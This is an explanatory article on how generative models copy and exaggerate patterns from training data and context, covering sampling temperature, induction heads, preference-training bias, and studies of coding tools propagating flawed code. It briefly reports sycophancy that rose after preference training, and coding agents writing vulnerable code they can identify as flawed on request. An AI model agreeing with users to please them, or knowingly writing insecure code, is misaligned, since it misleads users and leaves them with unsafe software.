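# How generative models copy and amplify patterns in their training data and context

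## What it means for a model to copy a pattern and to amplify it

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, code, images or sound after training on a large collection of examples. The best-known kind is the large language model, which underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and most tools that write software. A generative model's output repeats patterns from its training examples, including turns of phrase, layouts, ways of handling an error, and mistakes. It also repeats patterns from the text or code a user provides. Whether a model only reproduces a pattern or makes it more common than it was in the source material is disputed. People use "amplification" loosely for both, as the software consultancy Thoughtworks did in its memo *In-line assistance* (2023), on coding assistants that copy bad code from nearby files.

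### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To generate text, including essays and whole computer programs, software repeatedly draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added in the example, the most likely next token is "the", at 77%.

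In Python, a programmer writes `except Exception:` to introduce the code that runs if something goes wrong, and the next token determines what happens to the error. If that token is `pass`, which means "do nothing and carry on", the program discards the error without a record. A call to a logging function would have recorded it. Most programmers consider the silent version a bad habit, but it is common. Prose has similar habits. In "These results underscore the need for further research", the third word is "underscore", though "show" would have worked as well.

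What a model predicts depends on its context, which is everything it receives when it produces output: the user's request, standing instructions from the developer, files, examples, and its own earlier text. A `pass` that the model wrote near the top of a file is therefore part of the context for every error handler further down. During training, by contrast, the model always gets the true text up to each point and never its own guesses, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools to read, edit and run code over many steps, gathers much of its context itself. When it opens files in the repository (the store that holds a project's code), their contents become part of the context.

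A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, tokens come up at the rates the model assigns them. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. In the textbook example, the probability of "all" rises from 44% to 59% when the temperature falls to 0.5, and to 95% at 0.1, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. The extreme case of lowering the temperature is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Jurafsky and Martin describe the resulting text as generic and often repetitive.

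Suppose a model has learned that `pass` follows `except Exception:` 60% of the time and a logging call follows it the other 40%. At a temperature of 1, the model writes `pass` in 60% of cases. Halving the temperature raises that to 69%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%, without changing what the model learned. Some of the amplification can therefore happen after the model has computed its probabilities. Users of recent commercial models often cannot check for this. Any temperature other than the default produces an error on Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), and Anthropic's Python library dropped the setting in August, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

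### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over billions of tokens of web pages, books and code. After each prediction, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that actually came next more probable. If `pass` follows in 60% of the training code, these adjustments move the model's probability towards 60%. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a user told a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model responded with another instruction, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This response is useless as an answer but reasonable as a continuation, since a page with one such exercise often has several.

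Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, which trains the model to predict good answers to many thousands of requests. They then use preference training, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers to the same request. This training makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. Next, they use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents this sequence for an open model, along with extra phases of base training that most introductions leave out.

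Pretraining and instruction tuning reward a model for matching some source, while preference training rewards it for winning comparisons, which don't show how often the winning choice should appear. If raters slightly prefer "underscore" to "show", training on their choices could make the model use "underscore" far more often than any text does. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often a small version of Olmo 3 sides with the user at different stages of post-training. The rate more than doubled after preference training, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down. A habit in a finished assistant could therefore have come from post-training or from the web.

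### Why anyone wants a model that copies

Generative models are useful in large part because they can copy from context. A user can put two or three worked examples in a request, and the model will carry out a new task in the same manner. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the effect ends with the conversation. Even examples with wrong answers can improve the results. Jurafsky and Martin take this to mean that examples mainly demonstrate the task and the format of the output.

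A team that logs every error wants an assistant to log errors too, preferably without anyone having to write the rule down. The same goes for spelling, names, layout and the tone of a company's letters. Copying also affects safety. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents wrote safer code when the surrounding code was safe and more vulnerable code when it was vulnerable. Thoughtworks' undated guide, *getting started with github copilot*, says that copying creates "either the good or the bad kind of consistency". A tool that ignored its surroundings would avoid the bad kind, but it would be much worse at the job.

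### Copying, exaggeration, spread and compounding

Suppose 60% of the error handlers in a project use `pass`, and the team asks a model for more code. If about 60% of the new handlers also use `pass`, the model has copied the pattern.

If 90% of a model's outputs show a pattern that is less common in its training data or context, the model has exaggerated the pattern. A model can also exaggerate a pattern by making it stronger. An error handler that silences errors in the whole program is a stronger version of one that silences errors in a single risky line. Similarly, an essay in which every finding "underscores" something takes the mannerism further than the essays the model imitated, even if the word appears in the same number of essays.

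A pattern spreads when it appears in new places, even if its rate stays the same. Suppose a project has twenty files with five handlers each, and 60 of the 100 handlers swallow their errors. If an agent adds ten similar files at the same rate, the percentage doesn't change, but the number of silent handlers rises from 60 to 90, and the new ones are in parts of the program that didn't exist before. For a security flaw, the count may well matter more than the percentage, because each new instance is another possible way in. A study that reports only rates would classify this as copying and miss the spread.

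Amplification can compound only if the model's output goes into the project or onto the web and later serves as context or training data for more output. Each round must also exaggerate the pattern in the same direction. If the model copies exactly every time, the share of `pass` stays around 60%, apart from chance, however many rounds there are. If each round multiplies the odds of `pass` by 1.5, its share rises from 60% to 69%, then to 77% and 84%. A pattern can therefore come to dominate through modest exaggeration that is hard to notice in any single piece of work. Sun and colleagues suggest that security flaws may accumulate this way, with each vulnerable piece of code becoming a template for the next, but their experiments cover only one step of the cycle.

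Nothing stops a habit from growing in all of these ways at once.

### What the output is compared with

Any claim that a model amplifies a pattern needs a baseline. For example, a model that uses `pass` in 90% of its exception handlers has amplified the pattern if the source used it in 60%, copied it if the source used it in 90%, and slightly reduced it if the source used it in all of them. Researchers use three baselines.

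The most direct comparison is with the training data, because a model exaggerates a pattern when it produces it more often than the material it learned from. This data is also the hardest to get, since the companies behind closed models do not publish the details of their training. Even with the data, someone has to decide which part to compare against. For example, `pass` might follow in 60% of all code but in 85% of beginners' tutorials. If the user's request reads like a tutorial, a model that writes `pass` 85% of the time is copying the relevant part of its data, but a comparison with the overall average would make it look like exaggeration.

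Comparing a model's output with human work on the same task is more practical, because it shows what changes when a model does the writing. If programmers would have silenced 40% of the errors and the model silences 60%, the software gets worse, whatever the cause. But the comparison doesn't show where the increase came from, since the model may be faithfully reproducing a rate of 60% on the web. The result also depends on which humans are used, because experts and students set very different standards.

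*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, divided by the same figure for the people the model is supposed to represent. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as theirs, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices, a narrowing known as mode collapse. On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The models could have been exaggerating the popular answers or accurately copying some other source, since they had not been trained to reproduce these surveys. The researchers then trained them on the survey answers themselves, which gave the comparison a known source. With enough of this data, the ratios came close to 1.

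The third baseline is the same model on the same task without the context in question. Everything else stays fixed, including the habits the model learned in training, so this comparison isolates the effect of the context and does not measure the effect of training. A rise over this baseline does not prove exaggeration. Suppose a model writes `pass` in 30% of cases in an empty project and in 50% when it works in the project where 60% of handlers are silent. The surrounding code has clearly made the model's code worse, but the model still writes silent handlers less often than the project does. Sometimes the context cannot be removed. Sun and colleagues could not take the related code out of real C and C++ projects without breaking the task, so there they compared safe surrounding code with unsafe surrounding code. That comparison measures the gap between the two, but not how much of it comes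 from the unsafe code doing harm and how much from the safe code helping.

### Three readings of the evidence

On one view, models simply reproduce the patterns in their sources. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, so a model that has seen "the professor said that he" often enough will tend to write "he" after "professor". The convergence that Skobelev and colleagues observed fits this view well. If this view is right, problems in a model's output come from its sources, and the remedy is better data and tidier repositories. A pattern that appears much more often in a model's output than in a properly matched source would be hard to explain this way.

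Others hold that models exaggerate, making common patterns more common, but this view has to be limited to particular models and tasks. Sampling at a low temperature necessarily has this effect, and Olmo 3's agreement with users jumped during a single stage of post-training. Where models do exaggerate, cleaning up the source data would be only a partial remedy, because training and sampling would still enlarge whatever majority remained. When Skobelev and colleagues tested the same four models on programming problems, however, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some of the models were more varied than the human programmers.

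The remaining view, which is about judgement more than rates, is that models can often tell a good pattern from a bad one and follow the bad one anyway. Sun and colleagues asked coding agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written, and the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar flawed code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. The review request prompted the agents to look for bugs, which the original task did not, and an explanation given afterwards may not describe what actually produced the code. Still, the first figure is hard to explain by ignorance alone. This view is compatible with either of the others, since a model could override its own judgement at the source's rate or well above it. It suggests a different kind of remedy, which is to get the model to apply,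 while it writes, a check that it can already carry out when asked.

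## Why predicting text copies patterns, and what makes the copy exaggerated

The training that produces a base model rewards accurate copying. A model that overproduces a common pattern scores worse than one that matches the pattern's rate in the training text, so exaggeration must have another cause. It can come from too little data, a low sampling temperature, or a later stage of training with a different aim.

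### The lowest loss comes from matching the source

Developers train base models to minimise cross-entropy loss. For each token of training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so the loss is large when the model gave nearly all the probability to a different token. Suppose again that `pass` follows `except Exception:` 60% of the time and a logging call follows it 40% of the time. If the model gives `pass` the probability q, its average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is 0.673 when q is 60%, 0.693 when q is 50% and 0.984 when q is 90%. If q were 100%, the average loss would be infinite, because logging calls do occur and the model would have given them zero probability.

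The same holds for any number of options. If p is the source's probabilities and q is the model's, the average loss equals the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the source is, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q). The divergence is zero when the model matches the source and positive otherwise. Training can't change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by bringing q closer to p.

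This applies separately to each context, so the best prediction in a tutorial is the rate found in tutorials, not the rate in all code. The argument depends on plenty of data, a network flexible enough to represent the pattern, and training that finds the best weights. It also covers only contexts like those in the training data, and a coding agent that has just opened thirty files with the same flaw may be in a context very unlike them.

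Many researchers expect models to fall short of this ideal by losing some of the variety in their training data. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) states the common view that this would happen even if the data reflected the world perfectly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han, whose survey results appeared above, tested this view mathematically and experimentally.

### How often two answers match

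The ratio they used on the surveys, the collision ratio, is R = C(model)/C(target). Here C, the collision probability, is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a list of possible answers, C(p) = Σ p(a)². A 60/40 split gives 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so a model that turned 60/40 into certainty would have an R of 1/0.52, or 1.92. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities has a limit:

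|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof treats C as the probability of one event, that two draws match. C therefore can't differ between p and q by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in probability that any event can have. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the divergence between those distributions. Drawing twice doubles the divergence, which cancels the half, so the gap in C is at most the square root of the divergence between p and q. If the source is 60/40 and the model is 69/31, the gap is 0.052 and the limit is 0.135. A model whose loss is very close to the minimum therefore can't be much more or less repetitive than its source.

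To see what happens further from the minimum, Skobelev and colleagues built two artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 100 small models on each language at each of 100 sample sizes. For one language, the models started from random weights, which spread probability widely. They were too varied when trained on the least data, but most became too repetitive with more. For the other language, the models started out favouring a few common tokens, and their collision ratio was about 4.5 after training on 500 sequences.

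Part of this repetitiveness comes from ordinary error. Suppose one model learns the 60/40 split as 70/30 and another learns it as 50/50. Their average is right, but their collision probabilities are 0.58 and 0.50, which average 0.54, slightly above the true 0.52. Random errors that cancel out across models in this way always raise the average C. Errors that all the models share can raise or lower it, depending on whether they shift probability toward the source's common options or its rare ones.

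The other two experiments used human data. In the survey experiment, about 3,000 training examples were enough to bring every model's median ratio within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller amounts sometimes moved the ratio away from 1. On an American survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it fell back towards 1. In the programming experiment, the researchers compared the structure of programs, ignoring comments and variable names. Training on accepted human solutions moved the variety of all four models' programs towards the human level, including the two models whose programs had started out more varied than the programmers' own.

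These results count against the idea that learning from examples inevitably exaggerates, but R doesn't detect every error. A model that turned 60/40 into 40/60 would have an R of exactly 1 even though it favoured the wrong answer. The bound also weakens as answers get longer, because small errors add up over many tokens. With an average divergence of 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a total divergence of 1, and the bound then allows any gap. Finally, the experiments tested only training on examples from the target distribution. Skobelev and colleagues point out that preference training can have a different target distribution, in which case more data won't close the gap.

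### How a few bad examples change the prediction

A model that perfectly matches the distribution of its training data will still write worse code when its context contains bad code. Suppose 10% of the authors in the training data are careless and omit a safety check 80% of the time, while the rest omit it 10% of the time. With no other information, the best prediction is an omission rate of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%.

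Now suppose the file already has one place where the check is missing. Of every 17 omissions, careless authors made 8 and careful authors made 9, so the chance that this author is careless rises from 10% to 47%. The predicted chance of an omission at the next place is 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1, or about 43%. This chance rises to 71% after two omissions and 79% after three. It can never pass 80%, because even careless authors include the check one time in five.

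Good examples lower the prediction in the same way, though it has less room to fall. One place where the check is present lowers it from 17% to about 12%, and three lower it to just above 10%, the careful authors' rate. For a file with three checks and one omission, in any order, the prediction is just under 11%, so in this example a few good cases nearly cancel a bad one.

The rise from 17% to 79% is copying, because among training files that begin with three omissions, the fourth check is also missing 79% of the time. It looks like amplification if the baseline is the same model with an empty file. The pattern also doesn't compound when the model reads its own output. If the model writes many files from scratch and samples at its own predicted rates, some files will come to omit most checks, but only as many as careless authors would have written, and the overall omission rate stays at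 17%. Experiments on self-conditioning can test whether real models also behave this way after their own mistakes.

The example assumes that authors are consistent, that the model has learned the right proportions, and that whoever wrote the existing code will also write the next part. But someone who asks an assistant to extend a bad file usually wants what a careful author would add. Post-training can push a model in that direction, though the arithmetic suggests the effect may not last. If it cut the starting share of careless authors from 10% to 1%, the predicted chance of an omission would fall to about 11% at first, and three omissions would still raise it to 69%. This might be one reason why the agents that Sun and colleagues tested wrote flaws they could identify on request, since predicting how a file continues is a different task from judging its quality.

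### Circuits that continue a repeated sequence

The careless-author example describes an ideal predictor but doesn't explain how a neural network could do anything similar. The best-understood mechanism works at the level of single tokens. Modern language models contain many attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied one kind, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely to come next when A appears again.

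This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a file contains `ValueError: pass` and the model has just reached a second `ValueError:` (treated here as one token). The head in the earlier layer has already stored, at the position of `pass`, the information that the preceding token was `ValueError:`. The induction head matches the current token against this information, finds `pass`, and raises the probability that `pass` comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training, regardless of whether the second token was a good choice the first time.

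Induction heads seem to develop because repetition is so common in text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that the kind of matching these heads do could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training data. They then trained a billion-parameter model while leaving those tokens out of the loss, which removed most of the training signal for copying. After 5,000 training steps, the model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model that skipped the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were left out. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that whether these heads form depends strongly on how often and how reliably word pairs repeat in the training text.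 In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models given a separate built-in component for copying copied better and developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

Researchers disagree more about what else these heads do. Olsson and colleagues suggested that they might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as predictions improving as the context gets longer. They had strong causal evidence for small models with only attention layers, but mostly correlations for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support. It found that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance when all their induction heads were disabled.

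Larger models seem to learn tasks from examples mainly through function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated, rather than through induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled each kind of head in 12 models, sparing the heads that did both jobs. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling the function-vector heads reduced it sharply. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, which may explain why earlier studies confused their effects.

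Şahin and colleagues' results also support this. They tested tasks whose answers are not normally in the context, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. In the standard test, some of the worked examples happened to have the same answer as the question, and the ordinary model scored 20.6%, slightly above the 19.5% of the model trained without the copying reward. When those examples were removed, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the other model scored 22.1%. Copying apparently raised the ordinary model's score when an example contained the answer and lowered it otherwise.

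Models can also copy what code does without repeating its text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a set of heads that copy the meaning of whole words, separate from the heads that copy single tokens. After they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads, a model asked to repeat a Python loop wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension. A model could also reproduce a flaw this way in different code, which a search for duplicated text might miss.

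Even in small models, copying depends on more than attention heads. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), disabling the strongest induction head in the smallest of eight models harmed copying, but disabling the ordinary processing block in the same layer harmed it more. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the mechanism gets more complex in larger models but still works by matching and retrieval. These findings don't show that induction heads exaggerate patterns. The heads raise the probability of a repeated token, and ordinary training should adjust the size of that increase until it fits the training text. In unfamiliar contexts, the same increase could be too large.

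### Lower temperature turns a majority into a rule

At a temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities before rescaling, which turned the 60/40 split in the earlier example into 69/31. The collision ratio in that example is 1.10, compared with 1.92 when the software always takes the most likely token. This is a description of what the software does, so the argument holds whenever T is below 1 and the two options differ in a single token.

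In the careless-author example, a low temperature can reduce a fault or exaggerate it. The table shows how often the model omits the next check.

| Already in the file | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Likeliest token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| One omission | 43% | 36% | 0% |
| Two omissions | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Three omissions | 79% | 93% | 100% |

A low temperature makes the code safer than the average of its source in a clean file, but worse after two omissions, when the omission rate is already above 80%, the maximum for any author in the training data. A tool that always picks the most likely token would seem perfectly reliable until the second omission and then fail every time.

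The turning point can come sooner if there are several ways to do the right thing. After one omission, the check still has a probability of 57%. But suppose programmers write it in three equally common ways that begin with different tokens. Each then has a probability of 19%, against 43% for leaving the check out, so the most likely next token is the one that begins the version without it. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely token, even when another behaviour is more likely overall, so at T = 0.5 the omission rate would rise from 43% to 63%.

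In longer passages, a model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck in a loop, repeating the same phrase. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) gives two explanations. One is that models learn to repeat from repetitive training text. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive data produced more repetitive output. The other is that copying circuits, such as induction heads, cause the loops. The two explanations are compatible, since repetition in the data leads those circuits to form. Loops are also a clear case of compounding, because each repeat adds to the context that makes the next repeat likely.

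Temperature can't account for all of the exaggeration. The LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random day of the week, while an even choice would give each day about 14%. When Gemma-3 names a city, four cities make up 75% of its answers. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to make outputs more varied, attributes some of this narrowing to post-training data and the weights models learn from it.

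### When raters prefer the familiar

Preference training gives models a reason to exaggerate, because it trains them to win comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias: given two answers of equal quality, they tend to prefer the more familiar-sounding one. The researchers represent the score that an answer y to a prompt x receives as

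r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and π_ref is the probability that a reference model, such as the base model, gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number α sets the strength of the bias. (The full formula also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.)

Preference training looks for a model π that earns a high average score without moving too far from the reference model. Developers express this as maximising the average of r minus β·KL(π‖π_ref), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. This problem has a known solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting the biased score for r turns part of the exponential into π_ref raised to the power α/β, which leaves

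π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and only the power matters. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. Odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, become 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, so the split becomes about 92/8 and R is about 1.6. With β = 1, the same bias would only produce 65/35. The effect is like sampling at a low temperature, except that it is built into the weights and applies to whole answers. A stock joke that always has the same wording can therefore gain probability relative to a more common theme that people phrase in many ways. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same one every time, about a car that got a flat tyre from a fork in the road.

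To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. Measuring typicality with two different base models gave estimates of 0.57 and 0.65. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. Some of this apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity, since equally correct answers can differ in quality and familiar wording may be clearer.

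The estimate also doesn't match the formula exactly, because it uses the average log-probability per token rather than the probability of the whole answer. The two agree for one-token answers. For two 100-token answers with odds of 60 to 40, the per-token difference is tiny, and an α of 0.57 with β = 0.1 would move the split only from 60% to 60.6%. The effect can be much larger when answers differ noticeably in style. With the same β, an advantage of one standard deviation in typicality would multiply an answer's odds by about 33. The estimate supports the direction of the argument, but the 92/8 split remains an illustration. The derivation also assumes that training reaches its optimum and that one model can serve as both the measure of typicality and the starting point.

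Zhang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that typicality bias is only part of the cause. They measured how different a model's poems were from one another at several stages of post-training. The base model scored 45.4%. Instruction tuning, which involves no comparisons between answers, lowered the score to 20.8%, and preference training then lowered it to 10.8%. Some of the first, larger drop may be harmless, since a base model's variety can include text that ignores the request.

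Preference training can exaggerate other features in the same way. In large projects, a reward model trained on people's choices often scores the answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) examined the bias of reward models toward long answers, bold text and exclamation marks. One reward model picked the better answer in 95% of pairs when that answer was longer and in 78% when it was shorter. When this reward model was used to label training data for a version of Gemma 2, Gemma's answers became 28% longer on average. With a penalty for length, they grew by only 7%, and Gemma did better in comparisons that adjust for length. A reward that happened to favour a group of words, such as the names of creatures, could likewise make those words more common.

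### Asking for several answers at once

If preference training has hidden a model's variety without destroying it, a different prompt might bring it back. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but a request for a set with probabilities should get the most typical set, which can contain varied jokes. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a set could reproduce the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities were accurate, but they don't prove that the probabilities will be accurate.

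In one test, models asked directly to name a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was instead asked for a distribution, its probabilities were close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, with a divergence of 0.12. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Anthropic's training data, but the comparison suggests that the model had learned something like the frequencies in its training data and that asking directly exaggerated the states it favoured. In creative writing, asking for a distribution made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, and in the test with poems it kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety after preference training.

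Asking for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, may add little to asking for several answers at once. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93 and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. The gap between the plain list and verbalized sampling was larger for poems (2.07 and 2.39) and stories (2.76 and 3.06). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all the answers at once, on questions with many correct answers. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple prompt covered 92.8% of the possibilities and a version that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the simple prompt covered 92.4% and the version with probabilities 93.8%.

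## Experiments that change the code around a task

Researchers can test how surrounding code affects a model's output by changing that code and keeping the task the same. They have run such experiments since 2021, at first on tools that complete a line or a function and more recently on coding agents that search a repository on their own. Most found that flawed code nearby makes new code worse, by anything from a few percentage points to more than ninety, though one found almost no effect.

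### One function in the prompt

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test by OpenAI of Codex, the model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The researchers gave Codex example solutions before each new problem. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex solved fewer problems than when they were correct, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models. This makes sense for a model trained only to predict text, since buggy code tends to come with more buggy code and a better predictor is better at picking up that pattern.

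Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave Copilot 17 versions of a prompt to finish a Python function that removes an email address from a database of subscriptions. If the function pastes the address straight into a database command, an attacker can enter a command instead of an address. This flaw is called SQL injection. With the original prompt, 6 of Copilot's 25 completions had the flaw. When the researchers added another database function with the flaw, 17 of 18 usable completions had it too. When they wrote the added function safely, none of 18 completions did.

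The original prompt's rate of flawed completions is probably too low to use as a baseline. Eleven of the other 14 edits also raised the number of flawed completions, including trivial edits such as indenting with tabs (9 of 25) and rewording a comment (10 of 25). Across the 15 prompts without an added function, 36% of completions had the flaw. Even from that higher baseline, adding a single relevant function raised the rate to almost 100% or lowered it to zero.

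### Flawed code inside comments

Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program but a language model still receives as context. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 Python files with a known defect, cut out the defective lines, and asked the coding tools Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap. They then put the defective lines back as a comment, at 11 positions near the gap, and asked again. They ran both tools with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

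Without the comment containing defective code, 39% to 59% of completions contained the original defect, depending on the tool and model. Adding the comment raised these rates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. The 58% in the paper's summary is a relative increase, from 416 defects to 658 in 1,000 completions. Comments with defect-free code led to fewer defects than comments with defective code, so extra clutter doesn't explain the whole rise. Only about a fifth of the files had a security flaw, and in about a third the defect was hard-to-maintain code.

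The effect depended on the tool as well as the model. In Copilot, a defective comment raised the defect rate by 17 to 24 points when it was below the gap, but by only 2 to 5 when it was above. Cursor showed no such pattern with the same two models. Huang and colleagues suspect that the way Copilot assembles the prompt gives more weight to code below the gap.

Even with the second half of the commented-out code deleted, the tools produced more defects than they did with no comment. The researchers take this as evidence that the tools reason about the flaw and don't just copy it. But half of a familiar snippet may be enough for a model to predict the rest, especially if the same public file was in its training data.

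They also tried adding the instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code", which cut the number of defects by 5% to 22%. They consider this inadequate, but most of the defects would have appeared without the commented-out code, so it is fairer to count only the extra defects it caused. The instruction removed 96 of the 173 extra defects for GPT-4o in Copilot and 37 of 162 for Claude in Cursor. For GPT-4o in Cursor, it reduced the total from 499 to 390, below the 426 defects that appeared with no commented-out code. The instruction may therefore have done more than stop the model from using the commented-out code, though nobody tested it on files without any.

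### Bugs that models may remember

The high defect rates without any comment suggest another source of flaws. The files came from popular public projects, so the models may have seen the defective lines in training. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven older models for this kind of memorization in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs and their fixes, and asked each model to continue the code from just before the buggy line, so the bug itself was not in the context.

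Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, although their figures for the seven models average about 37%. The rate ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o reproduced the buggy line 152 times and the corrected line 151 times, roughly as one would expect if both versions had appeared equally often in its training data.

A model that reproduces a buggy line exactly may not have remembered it. In one example, a program should get one value from `p1` and another from `p2`, but the historical bug used `p1` where `p2` belonged, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. A programmer or a model could easily do this by repeating the pattern of an earlier line. The researchers also found similar results with bugs from 2021 to 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen. They classified each completion by how closely its text resembled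 the buggy or the corrected line, without running the code. Some of the matches probably come from memory and some from easy mistakes, and neither is copying from a flawed example in the context.

### Agents that choose what to read

In all of these tests, the researchers decided what the model would see. Sun and colleagues studied two settings in which a coding agent opens files for itself.

In one setting, an agent had to write the server side of a small web application from a specification. One application, for example, stores text templates and fills in the blanks. The 96 tasks combined 24 applications with four programming frameworks. The project contained zero to five other finished applications, which the agent could read but didn't need. Sun and colleagues made two working versions of each finished application, one secure and one insecure. The agent succeeded only if its application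 passed every functional test and withstood every attack in the test suite.

The success rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with no neighbours, and 4.4 points higher with secure ones. These effects are small. Each agent made 288 attempts in each condition, so Claude Opus 5's loss of 2.1 points amounts to six attempts, and GLM 5.3's gain of 1.4 points amounts to four. Still, all three agents' success rates changed in the expected direction with both kinds of neighbour. In a version of the test with instructions to follow the existing style, both effects were larger with five neighbours than with one. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 9.0 points from secure neighbours and lost about 3.5 to insecure ones.

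The other setting used real projects in C and C++, languages in which a faulty program can read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Sun and colleagues deleted code where a project had once had such a flaw and asked agents to write it again from a short description that didn't mention the danger. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions that differed only in the similar code elsewhere in the project, which was all or mostly safe in one version and all or mostly unsafe in the other. To test a solution, the researchers built the program and gave it an input known to trigger the original flaw.

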